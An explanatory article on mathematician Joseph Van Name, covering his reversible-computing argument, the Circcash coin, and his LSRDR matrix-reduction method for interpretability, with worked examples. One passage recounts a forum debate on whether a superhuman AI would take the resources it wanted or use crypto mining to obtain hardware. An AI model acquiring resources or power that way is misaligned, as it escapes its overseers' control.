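# Joseph Van Name's case for LSRDRs as a route to interpretable and safer machine learning

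## Who is Joseph Van Name, and how did a cryptocurrency lead him to AI safety?

Joseph Van Name is a mathematician and cryptocurrency creator who argues that AI would be easier to understand, and so safer, if people built it from models whose training reaches the same result every time. His main example is his own method, the L_{2,d}-spectral radius dimensionality reduction (LSRDR), which replaces a list of large matrices with a list of small ones. He hopes LSRDRs and similar methods can help people interpret neural networks, the models behind today's chatbots, or perform some of the networks' tasks.

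He has a PhD in mathematics, and his early papers have nothing to do with AI. The *Joseph Van Name* page on the MaRDI portal, a still-incomplete German database of mathematical research, lists seven works dated 2011 to 2018, in topology, algebra and set theory.

The last of the seven is a monograph of more than 130 pages on Laver tables. A Laver table is a multiplication table for the numbers 1 to 2ⁿ whose operation ∗ satisfies x ∗ (y ∗ z) = (x ∗ y) ∗ (x ∗ z). For example, in the table for 1 to 4, with x = 1, y = 2 and z = 1, the left side is 1 ∗ (2 ∗ 1) = 1 ∗ 3 = 2 and the right side is (1 ∗ 2) ∗ (1 ∗ 1) = 4 ∗ 2 = 2. Richard Laver discovered these tables in the late 1980s while studying some of the strongest axioms of infinity in set theory. Van Name (2018), in *Generalizations of Laver tables*, extended them to richer structures and included a section on possible uses in cryptography. He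 also computed many patterns in the new tables, most of which nobody had proved or explained. In his later work on LSRDRs, too, he has found patterns by computation faster than they have been proved.

In July 2023 Van Name introduced himself on LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place. He gave the formula for LSRDRs and explained that he had devised them to test ciphers but now saw more promise in machine learning. He thought they were harmless for the time being because they could not replace neural networks. One reader, who had been wondering whether code-breaking methods could help with quality checks on machine-learning products, found the idea promising and asked for more. Van Name replied that it was too early to say much about best practices. On 4 August he added that people on the site seemed to dislike mathematics and that he should probably go elsewhere,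 but he was still posting there about LSRDRs in 2025.

### The vocabulary of his argument

A machine-learning model is a formula with adjustable numbers in it. Training means adjusting those numbers, usually in many small steps, so that the model does better at some task. The starting values, usually random, are called the initialisation, and the quantity that training tries to maximise is called the fitness function. Most engineers equivalently minimise a quantity called the loss. In gradient ascent, a very common training method, the computer works out which small change to the numbers would raise the fitness fastest, makes that change, and repeats until no small change helps. The result is a local maximum, which need not be the best possible setting.

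The fitness function f(x) = 2x² − x⁴, where x is the only adjustable number, has two peaks of equal height, at x = 1 and x = −1. Training climbs to 1 if it starts at 0.1 and to −1 if it starts at −0.1. Two engineers using the same data and method could therefore end up with different models only because their training started from different random points. Van Name regards this dependence on chance as an obstacle to interpretability, the degree to which people can understand what a trained model has learned and why it gives its outputs.

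LSRDRs work on matrices. A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers, and a square one acts as a rule for turning one list of numbers (a vector) into another of the same length. Most vectors change direction, but those that only stretch, shrink or flip are called eigenvectors, and the factor that multiplies each one is its eigenvalue. For example, the 2×2 matrix with rows (−1, 2) and (2, −1) sends (1, 1) to itself, so the eigenvalue is 1, and sends (1, −1) to (−3, 3), so the eigenvalue is −3.

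*Interpreting a dimensionality reduction of a collection of matrices* defines the spectral radius ρ(A) as the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues of A, which is 3 here. It measures how fast vectors grow when the matrix acts on them repeatedly. Starting from (1, 0), the matrix A produces (−1, 2), (5, −4), (−13, 14) and (41, −40). Their lengths are roughly 2.2, 6.4, 19.1 and 57.3, and each step comes closer to tripling the length.

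### The case for reversible computers

Van Name came to AI through computer hardware. He believes the future of computing is reversible computation, which never erases information, so a machine can undo every step. Ordinary computers erase information all the time. A computer that adds 2 and 2 and keeps only the 4 has lost the inputs, because the 4 could also have come from 1 and 3. A reversible adder would keep one input along with the sum, so that subtracting 2 from 4 recovers the other.

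The loss matters because erasing information uses energy. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, proved in 1961 that a computer, whatever its design, must give off a minimum amount of heat for each bit it erases, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?*. The minimum is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the absolute temperature. At 300 K, roughly room temperature, this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Erasing a gigabyte need take only a tiny amount of energy, no more than 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹ joules.

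Van Name's argument rests on larger figures. In 2023 he estimated that a reliable irreversible operation takes about 100 kT of energy, because the signal has to stand out against thermal noise. By the usual estimate, noise flips a bit behind an energy barrier E with a probability of about e^(−E/kT) per attempt. That probability is one half for a barrier of kT ln 2 and about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ for a barrier of 100 kT. He then added a margin for imperfect hardware and arrived at thousands of kT or more per operation. (Taken literally, his wording, thousands of times 1000 kT, means millions of kT.) He concluded that ordinary chips have little room left to improve.

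That conclusion is less secure than Landauer's theorem. The computer scientist Craig Gidney puts current computers many orders of magnitude away from Landauer's limit. He and Van Name can both be right, because if the practical floor is several thousand kT, ordinary chips can never close the last three or four factors of ten in that gap. But Van Name gave no derivation for the hardware margin, which the conclusion depends on. The 100 kT figure also applies only to conventional circuits, which erase a bit by throwing away the energy of the signal that carries it. A slower kind of erasure could in principle be reliable and use little more than kT ln 2.

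Reversible machines can use less energy, but they need more time and memory. Landauer gave up on them because a computer that keeps a record of every step soon fills its memory. In 1973 his colleague Charles Bennett showed that a machine could run the calculation forward, store the answer, then run the calculation backward to undo the intermediate steps without erasing any information. This takes twice as long. In 1989 Bennett proved that a computation with T steps and S units of memory on an ordinary machine needs at most on the order of T·(T/S)^ε steps and S·(1 + log(T/S)) units of memory on a reversible one, for any ε above zero, though the hidden constants grow as ε shrinks.

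Van Name calls these overheads modest. He also concedes that a reversible computer will never need fewer steps than an ordinary one, because an ordinary computer can imitate it step for step. The only benefit is lower energy use. Michael Frank (1999), who has worked on reversible chips since the 1990s, took much the same view in his doctoral thesis. He proved that pure reversibility lowers efficiency in the traditional models of computation, then argued that judicious use of it is worthwhile once the model includes heat and other physical limits.

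### Circcash

If reversible chips are the future, someone has to pay for the early ones, which will perform poorly. Van Name's answer was a cryptocurrency. In Bitcoin and similar coins, "miners" compete to add the next block of transactions to a shared ledger. Their computers run one input after another through a scrambling function until an output falls below a target, and the winner receives new coins. This work secures the ledger but has no other use. Van Name thought it wasted electricity that a better puzzle could put to good use.

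Van Name (2020) describes Circcash in its README, *Circcash integration/staging tree*, as an offshoot of Bitcoin and Litecoin with its own mining algorithm, Hashspin. Anyone can mine it on an ordinary computer. But Van Name has estimated that a mining algorithm can be made 99.9% reversible without the overheads that other software would incur, so an efficient reversible chip would be unusually well suited to mining. The first miner to own one would pay less for electricity than every competitor. Competitors would then have a reason to buy or build better reversible chips, which would in time spread from mining to the rest of computing.

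The coin's rules serve the same aim. Bitcoin halves its mining reward at intervals, which weakens the incentive unless the price rises. Circcash permanently pays 10 coins per block, with a new block about every two minutes. A development fund takes 12.5% at first, and miners share the rest, about 2.3 million coins a year. The fund's share ends once the coin is at least four years old and total mining has passed a threshold, or earlier if the developers choose.

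A prize of 2.3 million coins can finance a chip only if the coins are worth enough, and Van Name admitted in 2023 that reversible mining had no market capitalisation. He blamed a lack of education among cryptocurrency users. But the mechanism cannot work unless people buy the coins, however good the mining algorithm is.

In a post on the project's GitHub page, Van Name accepted that cheaper computing would also mean faster AI. He concluded that Circcash should advance AI safety as well as computing power, and that he should apply what he had learned from studying its mining algorithm to AI safety. He was not consistent about this. In another discussion that year, he wrote that reversible mining had no drawback apart from its lack of market value, and he advised anyone who feared that reversible computers would help AI take over to invest in a coin whose mining resists reversible hardware.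 He was also looking for investors in Circcash, so he had a financial interest in people believing the case for reversible mining.

### Would AI wait for reversible chips?

In 2023, a LessWrong user called Mitchell_Porter asked Van Name whether reversible computing would matter to human beings in the time left before superhuman AI. Porter recalled someone who had planned to create a superintelligence by building a computer network on the moon, until the internet made the lunar step unnecessary. Reversible computing looked to him like another such step, physically possible but not needed. He thought a cryptocurrency might have time to bring about a new generation of chips if superhuman AI were thirty years away, but he doubted it would now that GPT-4 existed.

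Van Name answered that the features on chips were already about 3 nanometres long and could not shrink much further, so superhuman AI on such hardware would need very large improvements in algorithms. He expected an "AI fall", in which progress would continue more slowly and the hype would settle to a proper level. This would be milder than the "AI winters" of past decades, when funding and interest had collapsed. If superhuman AI did come first, he thought it would want reversible hardware and might well use cryptocurrency mining to get it.

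Porter replied that this last idea assumed a gradual future in which people and many AI systems keep trading with one another. Porter argued that a single system that quickly became far more capable than everyone else would take the resources it wanted. Van Name thought such a takeover was unlikely to succeed on limited and inefficient hardware, and expected that several superhuman systems would find money useful.

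More than three years later, Porter's forecast has held up better. The AI fall has not come, and AI has kept improving quickly on irreversible chips. That does not refute Van Name's physics, because progress in AI depends on how much AI work the chips can do, not only on the energy each logic operation takes. Designers can increase the amount of work with faster memory or coarser arithmetic while barely changing the energy per operation. Van Name foresaw such gains in 2023 but doubted that they, together with better software, would be enough. So far they have helped AI improve to the point where it outdoes human specialists at some tasks. Whether that amounts to superhuman AI in Porter's sense is open to dispute, but it happened without reversible chips.

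Reversible hardware has also advanced, though more slowly. In 2022 Hannah Earley, then at the University of Cambridge, worked out exactly how the heat from a reversible computer depends on its speed, as Quanta Magazine reported in May 2025. The computer gives off less heat when it runs more slowly. In the simplest reversible circuits, the heat per operation falls in proportion to the speed, so twice as many chips running at half the speed would do the same work using half the energy. This arrangement suits AI because AI calculations split easily across many processors.

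Earley co-founded Vaire Computing, where she and Frank set out to build a commercial reversible chip. Peter Clarke reported in *Vaire tips ‘reversible computing’ circuit that recycles 50% of energy*, while the company was still waiting for its first physical test chip, that its simulations suggested one component, a resonator, would recycle half its energy. That would be a twofold saving in one circuit, while advocates hope for savings of orders of magnitude. Van Name expected cryptocurrency mining to be the first use of such chips, but Quanta Magazine's account of investors' interest focuses on AI and does not involve cryptocurrency.

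### From a mining algorithm to machine learning

Circcash led Van Name to machine learning through a security problem. To reward reversible hardware, he had to write his own cryptographic algorithm, and by his own account he launched the coin before he could examine that algorithm thoroughly. If the algorithm has a hidden regularity, a miner who spots it can find winning inputs with less work than everyone else and collect rewards meant for miners with the best chips.

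So he began to build tools for testing it, including LSRDRs. He applied the same idea to block ciphers, functions that scramble a fixed-length block of data using a secret key, such as the widely used Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). A cipher on 32-bit blocks rearranges the 2³² possible blocks, and a matrix with 2³² rows and columns can represent that rearrangement. Every such matrix leaves a vector unchanged if its entries are all equal, and setting aside that one direction leaves 2³² − 1 dimensions.

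That would explain the size of the matrices that Van Name says he must reduce to finish the job, which have 2³² − 1 rows and 2³² − 1 columns. Written out in full, each would have about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ entries. He lacked the computing power, so the method had not completed the task he invented it for when he began to recommend it for other things. He found that it could also represent words and graphs, and these uses turned his attention to interpretability.

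The connection between reversible computing and LSRDRs is historical. Van Name computes LSRDRs on ordinary machines, and an LSRDR is not a reversible computation. The method discards information by design, so in general nobody can recover the original large matrices from the small ones alone. The case for LSRDRs does not depend on whether his forecasts about chips are right or whether reversible hardware succeeds.

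## What is an LSRDR, and how is one computed?

Computing an LSRDR starts with a list of r square matrices, A₁ to A_r, each n×n. In an application, each matrix might stand for a word or for a link in a graph. The aim is to find r smaller matrices, X₁ to X_r, each d×d, that behave as much like the originals as possible. Because a 3×3 matrix can't be subtracted from a 100×100 one, Van Name needed another way to compare lists whose matrices differ in size. He works with real numbers, complex numbers and quaternions (a four-part extension of the complex numbers), but the formulas below are for real numbers.

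### Comparing two lists of matrices

The comparison uses the tensor product, which is defined for any two matrices, whatever their sizes. The tensor product A ⊗ B replaces each entry of A with a copy of B multiplied by that entry. For example, if A has rows (1, 2) and (0, 3) and B has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), then A ⊗ B has rows (0, 1, 0, 2), (1, 0, 2, 0), (0, 0, 0, 3) and (0, 0, 3, 0).

Van Name adds up A₁ ⊗ X₁ + … + A_r ⊗ X_r and takes the spectral radius of the total. The same number comes from a map that turns one n×d matrix Y into another:

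Γ(Y) = A₁YX₁ᵀ + … + A_rYX_rᵀ

Here ᵀ means swapping rows and columns. The spectral radius of this map is ρ(Γ), and its eigenvectors are n×d matrices. The map is often more practical than the tensor products because it works with smaller matrices. With n = 1,000 and d = 100, the sum of tensor products has 10 billion entries, while Y has 100,000.

A large ρ(Γ) could simply mean that the matrices have large entries, so Van Name divides by the result of comparing each list with itself. He writes Φ(A) for the map that sends Y to A₁YA₁ᵀ + … + A_rYA_rᵀ, and Φ(X) for the same map built from the small matrices. The L_2-spectral radius similarity is then

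ρ(Γ) / (√ρ(Φ(A)) · √ρ(Φ(X)))

provided neither factor in the denominator is zero. If every matrix is 1×1, the lists are just vectors, and the formula becomes the absolute value of cosine similarity, the usual measure of how closely two vectors line up.

The similarity always lies between 0 and 1, and the proof helps explain what it measures. The trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries, which equals the sum of its eigenvalues. If we raise the sum of tensor products to a high power k, the largest eigenvalues dominate the trace, so the trace grows roughly like ρ(Γ)ᵏ. Multiplying out the power gives one term for every way of choosing k matrices in order, with repeats allowed. Each term is the trace of that product of A's times the trace of the matching product of X's, so the total is a dot product between two very long vectors of traces. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this dot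 product cannot exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths, which grow roughly like the kth powers of the two factors in the denominator. So two lists are similar when their long products have traces in roughly the same proportions.

Parts of this mathematics have appeared elsewhere. Chen and Zhang (2015), in *On the Spectral Radius of Hadamard Products of Nonnegative Matrices*, proved an inequality that covers the case where each matrix in the two lists has one positive entry, in matching places, and zeros elsewhere. *The outer spectral radius and dynamics of completely positive maps* (2019) studies the factor √ρ(Φ(X)) under another name. Its main formula shows that when all products of k matrices from the list are added with weights whose squares sum to 1, the largest possible total grows by about this factor each time k increases by one.

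Van Name's computer experiments give some reference points for reading a similarity score:

- Two independent lists of r random matrices score about 1/√r, so lists of 100 matrices score about 0.1. The score varies little from one trial to the next, whereas the cosine similarity of two random vectors varies a lot.
- If each entry of a random list survives with probability α and otherwise becomes 0, the new list scores about √α against the old one.
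- If we keep only the m×m top-left corner of each random n×n matrix, the corners score about √(m/n) against the full matrices.

The last two suggest that discarding whole dimensions does less damage than discarding scattered entries. A corner a quarter as wide as the full matrix contains one sixteenth of the entries and scores about 0.5, while a random sixteenth of the entries scores about 0.25.

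Two different lists can have a score of 1, because the score does not change when every matrix in a list is multiplied by the same non-zero number λ, or when a change of coordinates replaces each X_j with CX_jC⁻¹ for one invertible matrix C. Two ordinary vectors that line up perfectly with a third must line up with each other, but this is not true of lists of matrices. For example, the lists (1, 0) and (0, 1), made of 1×1 matrices, have a similarity of 0. Yet each has a similarity of 1 to the list of two 2×2 matrices whose diagonals are (1, 0) and (0, 1), because that list contains both.

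### The definition, and an example with two answers

An LSRDR of A₁, …, A_r is a list of d×d matrices, with d smaller than n, whose similarity to the A's is at a local maximum. The A's stay fixed during training, so the fitness function can omit the factor that depends only on them, which leaves ρ(Γ)/√ρ(Φ(X)).

The following small example is this reference's own, not Van Name's. It uses the four matrices 3E₁₁, E₁₂, E₂₁ and 2E₂₂, where E_ij is the 2×2 matrix with a 1 in row i, column j and zeros elsewhere. With d = 1, each "small matrix" is a single number, so the task is to choose x₁, x₂, x₃ and x₄. The fitness is the spectral radius of the matrix with rows (3x₁, x₂) and (x₃, 2x₄), divided by the length of the vector (x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄).

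Keeping only the first matrix means choosing (1, 0, 0, 0), which has a fitness of 3. To get the similarity, we divide the fitness by √ρ(Φ(A)). On diagonal matrices, Φ(A) acts as the matrix with rows (9, 1) and (1, 4), and it sends everything off the diagonal to zero. Its largest eigenvalue is (13 + √29)/2, or about 9.19, whose square root is about 3.03. The similarity is therefore about 0.99. Keeping only the last matrix, with (0, 0, 0, 1), gives a fitness of 2 and a similarity of about 0.66.

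Both choices are local maxima. Near the first, at (1, a, b, c) with a, b and c small, the fitness is approximately

3 + ab/3 − (3/2)(a² + b² + c²)

The product ab is never more than (a² + b²)/2, so the gain from the middle term is always smaller than the loss from the last one. Near the second, at (c, a, b, 1), the fitness is approximately 2 + ab/2 − (a² + b² + c²), and the same argument applies. Along a straight line from (0, 0, 0, 1) towards the better answer, the fitness falls from 2 to about 1.66 before it rises. So even this list of four very simple matrices has at least two LSRDRs, one much worse than the other.

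### The projection behind the small matrices

The definition lets the X's be any d×d matrices. In his experiments, though, Van Name usually finds that they all come from the A's in the same way:

X_j = λRA_jS for every j

Here R is a d×n matrix, S is an n×d matrix and λ is a number. S maps a d-dimensional vector into n-dimensional space, A_j acts on it there, and R maps the result back to d dimensions. The same R and S work for every A_j. With n = 100, d = 10 and r = 50, the X's contain 5,000 numbers, but the A's and the 2,000 numbers in R and S determine them all up to the factor λ.

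He also finds that P = SR is a projection matrix, meaning that P² = P. It keeps a d-dimensional part of the original space and discards the rest. The projection need not be perpendicular. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 0) sends (x, y) to (x + y, 0), so it leaves vectors on the horizontal axis unchanged and moves all others onto it diagonally. In the four-matrix example, the better LSRDR has P = E₁₁, which keeps the first dimension, and the worse one has P = E₂₂, which keeps the second.

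P is the best thing to compare when checking Van Name's claim that training gives the same result each time, because two runs can end with X_j's that differ only by a change of coordinates. Replacing R with CR and S with SC⁻¹ changes every X_j to CX_jC⁻¹, but SC⁻¹CR is still SR, so P stays the same. If every run ends with the same P, they have all picked out the same part of the original space and discarded the rest in the same way.

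Sometimes P cannot be unique. R and S contain 2·n·d numbers, while the X's contain d²·r. If d·r is much smaller than 2n, R and S have far more freedom than the X's can constrain, and many different projections give equally good LSRDRs. In the extreme case of a single matrix A with d = 1, the fitness is ρ(A) for any non-zero X₁, so the LSRDR doesn't determine which direction to keep. In the four-matrix example, P is not unique for a different reason. There d·r and 2n are both 4, but the fitness function has two separate peaks.

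The bound of 0 to 1 is a theorem. The formula X_j = λRA_jS and the uniqueness of P are patterns Van Name has seen in experiments, and he says only that they typically hold.

### Computing an LSRDR by gradient ascent

The first method is ordinary gradient ascent. The computer starts with random X's and calculates how a small change in each entry would affect ρ(Γ). To do this, it can apply Γ to some matrix Y repeatedly, rescaling as it goes, until Y settles into the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. Doing the same with the transposed map gives a second matrix, Z. By a standard formula, a small change δΓ in the map changes the eigenvalue by ⟨Z, δΓ(Y)⟩ / ⟨Z, Y⟩, where the brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Y and Z therefore give the slope in every direction. Because the X's change only slightly at each step, the old Y and Z are good starting points for the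 next. Van Name says that an approximate gradient takes less computation than the definition suggests.

If training converges slowly, or if repeated runs give many different answers, Van Name takes it as a sign that an LSRDR may be the wrong tool for the data. He also expects the LSRDR with the highest fitness to be the easiest to find. This is sensible practical advice, but it requires several runs. Gradient ascent on the four-matrix example can settle on the worse answer, and that run alone would not show that a better one exists.

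### Computing one without gradients

In May 2025 Van Name described a second method, which looks for P directly. It uses the function f(x) = 3x² − 2x³, which moves numbers between 0 and 1 towards 0 if they are below 0.5 and towards 1 if they are above it, and leaves 0.5 unchanged. Applying f twice takes 0.9 to 0.972 and then 0.998, and 0.1 to 0.028 and then 0.002. A projection matrix has only 0 and 1 as eigenvalues, so if a matrix Q is nearly a projection, repeatedly replacing it with 3Q² − 2Q³ quickly turns it into one. Quantum chemists have long used the same polynomial and call the technique McWeeny purification.

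To choose the projection P to aim for, Van Name uses two more n×n matrices, G and H. H is the dominant eigenvector of the map that sends Y to the sum of the terms A_jY(PA_jP)ᵀ, and G is the dominant eigenvector of the transposed map. He observes that both are symmetric with no negative eigenvalues for an LSRDR. The columns of H span the space that P projects onto, and the columns of G span the space that Pᵀ projects onto. So P determines G and H, which in turn determine P. A common way to solve such circular equations is to start with a guess and keep updating it.

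The loop below follows that plan. The rescaling in step 2 and the exact correction in step 3 are this reference's own choices.

1. Choose a random projection P that keeps d dimensions, along with starting matrices G and H, which Van Name picks at random.
2. Replace H with the sum of the terms A_jH(PA_jP)ᵀ, and G with the sum of the terms A_jᵀG(PA_jP). Rescale both so that their traces equal 1.
3. Replace P with P + tHGᵀ, where t is a small positive number.
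4. Apply f to P a chosen number of times, s, and return to step 2.

Once P, G and H solve the equations, HGᵀ keeps and discards the same directions as P. The correction in step 3 then only moves some of P's eigenvalues slightly above 1, and applying f repeatedly brings them back to 1.

Van Name reports that his iteration typically converges at an exponential rate to a P that depends on t and s but not on the starting matrices. If f runs to convergence in every round, which he writes as s = ∞, the limit is typically the same projection that gradient ascent finds. These too are observations, and the four-matrix example is an exception. Suppose the loop above starts with a P that projects straight onto a line through the origin, with G and H both equal to P, a small t and s = ∞. If the line is less than about 58.5° from the first axis, P ends at E₁₁, the better answer. If the angle is larger,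 P ends at E₂₂. About 65% of randomly chosen lines therefore lead to the better answer, and the rest still lead to the second peak.

The iteration does help when d·r is much smaller than 2n. Many projections then give an equally good LSRDR, but Van Name says the iteration typically still converges to a single one. The case of a single matrix A with d = 1 shows how this can happen. The equations for G and H require P to keep the dominant eigenvector of A, so if A has only one dominant eigenvalue, they allow only one P, whereas the fitness function allows infinitely many.

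For large matrices, Van Name later added a version that never writes P out in full. It stores only S and R, using the identity

f(SR) = S · (3RSR − 2RSRSR)

to update one of them at a time. With n = 10,000 and d = 10, P has 100 million entries, but S and R have only 200,000 between them. One complication is that S and R can grow very large while their product stays the same, so the computer has to rebalance them as it goes.

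### Restricting the small matrices

In another version, Van Name requires every X_j to be of a particular kind, such as symmetric, antisymmetric or real. An operation T turns any d×d matrix into one of the required kind. For symmetric matrices, T(X) = (X + Xᵀ)/2. He then maximises the similarity using only matrices that T leaves unchanged. In this version d need not be smaller than n, since forcing the matrices to be symmetric is already a simplification.

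Typically, the earlier pattern becomes X_j = T(RA_jS) for every j, and two runs give the same answer up to a constant factor and a change of coordinates. Van Name warns that the method works for a handful of special choices of T but does not behave well for such operations in general. He has also found regularities in R and S that he cannot explain.

### How it differs from the singular value decomposition

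The singular value decomposition (SVD) is the standard tool for simplifying a single matrix. It factors any matrix M as UDVᵀ, where U and V only rotate or reflect and D stretches along the axes by amounts called singular values. Keeping the d largest singular values and setting the rest to zero gives the closest approximation to M that uses only d dimensions. M has only one set of singular values, but the directions that go with them are not fully determined when two singular values are equal.

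Van Name compared the two methods in a comment about transformers, the type of neural network behind most chatbots. Other researchers had found that the SVDs of a transformer's weight matrices, the grids of numbers that training adjusts, were often interpretable. He suspected that other methods based on eigenvalues would also give interpretable results, and might work better than the SVD. The SVD treats a weight matrix purely as a map from one space to another. But a neural network applies a non-linear function to each coordinate separately before and after many of its weight matrices, so the individual rows and columns carry meaning that a rotation would mix up. He also pointed out that the SVD's directions become unstable when two singular values are close, and that the leading directions may be unrelated to one another.

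To apply an LSRDR to one weight matrix, Van Name turns the matrix into a list by replacing each column v_j with the n×n matrix v_jv_jᵀ. The LSRDR of this list is then used to find a group of dimensions that belong together. He tested the idea on artificial data with two groups of random vectors. In one group, the first half of the coordinates had variance 1 and the second half had variance 0.1. In the other group, the variances were swapped. With equal numbers in each group, the overall variance is the same in every direction, so principal component analysis, which applies the SVD to data and keeps the directions of greatest variance, has no basis for choosing among them. The LSRDR's projection came out close to the one that keeps the first half of the coordinates, which is a real advantage on data of this kind. However, the set-up treats the two halves alike, so keeping the second half should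 be about as good, and there may well be a second peak there, as in the four-matrix example.

Van Name considers the SVD's reliability a drawback. Because the SVD always returns an answer, he compares it to a program that never gives an error message, while with an LSRDR, the user can at least tell that something is wrong if the result keeps changing between runs. The comparison is a little unfair, since singular values that are all about the same size also show that no small set of directions describes the matrix well.

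In *When performing a dimensionality reduction on tensors, the trace is often zero*, a post about a related method, Van Name accepts that mathematicians already have a well-developed theory of single matrices and that LSRDRs do not improve it. He expects them to help with tensors of order 3, which are three-dimensional blocks of numbers, or equivalently lists of matrices of the same size. The SVD loses many of its useful properties when extended to these tensors. When he recommended LSRDRs for transformers, he had not yet tried them on a neural network's weights, and he said he still needed to run experiments to see how well they worked.

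## What have his experiments found?

Van Name has tried LSRDRs and related methods mostly on mathematical objects: graphs, a model of quantum noise, an eight-dimensional number system and random tensors. He has also tried them on words and ciphers. Most of his findings are patterns he observed in computer experiments but has not proved, though some are simple enough to check by hand.

### Graphs and cliques

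A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with links, called edges, between some pairs of them. Van Name turns a graph with n vertices into a list of n×n matrices. An edge from vertex i to vertex j with weight w becomes wE_ij, the matrix with w in row i, column j and zeros everywhere else. An ordinary two-way edge gives two matrices, one for each direction.

In 2023 he reported that the LSRDR's projection matrix P is typically diagonal here, with d ones and n − d zeros, so the LSRDR keeps d whole vertices and drops the rest. This fits a broader pattern he had noticed, that if every matrix in the list carries one block of coordinates into one block, P usually splits into a separate projection for each block. In a graph each block is a single vertex, so each of these projections is 1×1 and must be 0 or 1.

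It usually keeps the set of d vertices with the highest score. A set's score is the spectral radius of the n×n matrix of squared weights, with zeros in every row and column that belongs to a vertex outside the set. The set's fitness is the square root of its score. In the earlier four-matrix example, the squared weights are 9, 1, 1 and 4, so the two single vertices have scores of 9 and 4 and fitness of 3 and 2.

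A slightly larger example is a triangle with vertices 1, 2 and 3 and a tail running from 3 to 4 to 5. With d = 3, there are ten possible sets of three vertices. The triangle scores 2, the three sets that form a path score √2 (about 1.41), and the other six contain only one edge and score 1, so the LSRDR should pick the triangle.

The score measures how well connected a set is. A walker who stays on the triangle has two choices at every step, so there are 3·2ᵐ walks of m steps. On a three-vertex path, the number of walks grows by a factor of only about √2 per step. If the squared weights are the probabilities that a system jumps from one state to another, the score gives the long-run chance per step that the system stays inside the set.

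By this reference's own calculation, the path 3–4–5 is also a local maximum, so the triangle is not the only LSRDR of this graph. Suppose training has reached that path and begins to bring in vertex 1 by giving matrices of small size s to the two directions of the edge between 1 and 3. The numerator of the fitness rises by about 12.5s² per cent and the denominator by at least 17.7s² per cent, so the fitness falls. Bringing in vertex 2 does not raise the fitness either, so a run that reaches 3–4–5 will stay there and not find the triangle.

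A clique is a set of vertices that are all linked to one another. In a simple unweighted graph, a clique of d vertices scores d − 1, and any set of d vertices that isn't a clique scores less. A method that always found the highest-scoring set would therefore show whether a graph contains a clique of a given size. That problem is NP-complete, so a fast method for every case would also give fast methods for many other hard problems, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists. Van Name accepted in 2023 that LSRDRs are only a heuristic here and would probably fail on exceptionally difficult graphs.

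By 2025 he was saying that LSRDRs could solve the clique problem in the average case, but he did not say which graphs he had averaged over, how large they were or how often the method succeeded. In an established average-case version of the problem, each pair of n vertices is linked with probability one half, then k vertices are chosen at random and all linked to one another, and the task is to find this hidden clique. *Finding a large hidden clique in a random graph*, by Alon, Krivelevich and Sudakov, gives a fast algorithm based on eigenvectors that almost always works when k is more than c√n, for any fixed c above zero.

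With 10,000 vertices, √n is 100, while the largest clique that arises by chance has about 20 vertices. *Revisiting the challenges of max-clique* (2018) reports experiments in which spectral methods detected hidden cliques down to about √n and a message-passing method reached about 0.61√n, or 61 vertices here. An exhaustive local search did better still on problems of practical size, and was the fastest. LSRDRs would need to beat that search to be useful for finding cliques, and Van Name has not published a comparison of the two.

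Before Van Name, Andersen and Cioabă, then at Microsoft Research and the University of California, San Diego, had looked for well-connected sets in this way. They published an algorithm for finding small subgraphs with a large spectral radius.

In *Joseph Van Name's Shortform*, a series of short LessWrong posts, Van Name describes a more direct search. It starts from a random set and swaps one member at a time for as long as the fitness improves. He tried three closely related fitness functions and found that repeated searches were short and typically ended at the same set. On the triangle with a tail, a search that uses the score above can still stop at 3–4–5, because no single swap from there raises the score.

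### Quantum noise

A qubit is the quantum version of a bit, and a 2ⁿ×2ⁿ matrix describes the state of n qubits. A quantum channel is a linear map that takes quantum states to quantum states. It can be written as a sum of terms A X A*, where X is the input state and A* is the transpose of A with each entry replaced by its complex conjugate. Van Name chose a channel that picks one of n qubits at random and scrambles it completely. He gave the LSRDR the 4n matrices A from this channel's sum, one from each term.

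With d = 1, the goal of training is to find 4n numbers z_k that maximise the spectral radius of z₁A₁ + … + z_{4n}A_{4n} divided by the length of the vector z. Van Name found that the best sum, after rescaling, has eigenvalues 0, 1, …, n, with k appearing C(n, k) times, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. For six qubits (n = 6), the counts are 1, 6, 15, 20, 15, 6 and 1. He made videos of training with six, seven and eight qubits, and said he had not tried to prove the result.

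The following short argument is this reference's own. The channel supplies four matrices for each qubit, and combinations of the four can produce any 2×2 matrix on that qubit. The sum is therefore B₁ + … + B_n, where B_j acts only on qubit j. The size of B_j, written b_j, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The squared length of z is then at least 2n(b₁² + … + b_n²), with equality for the usual choice of the four matrices.

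Matrices that act on different qubits commute, so every eigenvalue of the sum is a total of one eigenvalue from each B_j. None of these can be larger than b_j in absolute value. The fitness is therefore at most

(b₁ + … + b_n) / √(2n(b₁² + … + b_n²)) ≤ 1/√2

by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. To reach 1/√2, every B_j must be the same multiple of a perpendicular projection onto one direction. Each projection has eigenvalues 0 and 1, so the sum has the eigenvalue k once for every way of choosing which k projections contribute a 1. For n = 2 the totals are 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 1 + 0 and 1 + 1, which gives 0, 1, 1 and 2, as he observed.

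The same reasoning rules out local maxima below the global maximum. If any part of a B_j does not contribute to the largest eigenvalue, shrinking that part raises the fitness. If the contributions are unequal, making them more equal also raises it. Different runs of gradient ascent can still end at different matrices, because each qubit's projection may point in any direction, but they reach the same eigenvalues and fitness.

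Van Name reports another pattern for d = 2, again without proof. After rescaling, the map Γ has eigenvalues from 0 to n + 1, and the eigenvalue j appears 3·C(n − 1, j) + C(n − 1, j − 2) times. For two qubits, 0 and 1 each appear three times, and 2 and 3 each appear once. Keeping one qubit whole and projecting each of the others onto a single direction gives the same counts. The LSRDR probably does this, although the match does not prove that this choice is the best one.

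### Octonions

The octonions are an eight-dimensional number system in which the length of a product equals the product of the factors' lengths. Their multiplication is not associative, so (xy)z can differ from x(yz), and matrices cannot reproduce it directly. But left multiplication by a fixed octonion is a linear map, so an 8×8 matrix can represent it. Van Name took eight mutually perpendicular octonions of length 1 and wrote down the matrix for each.

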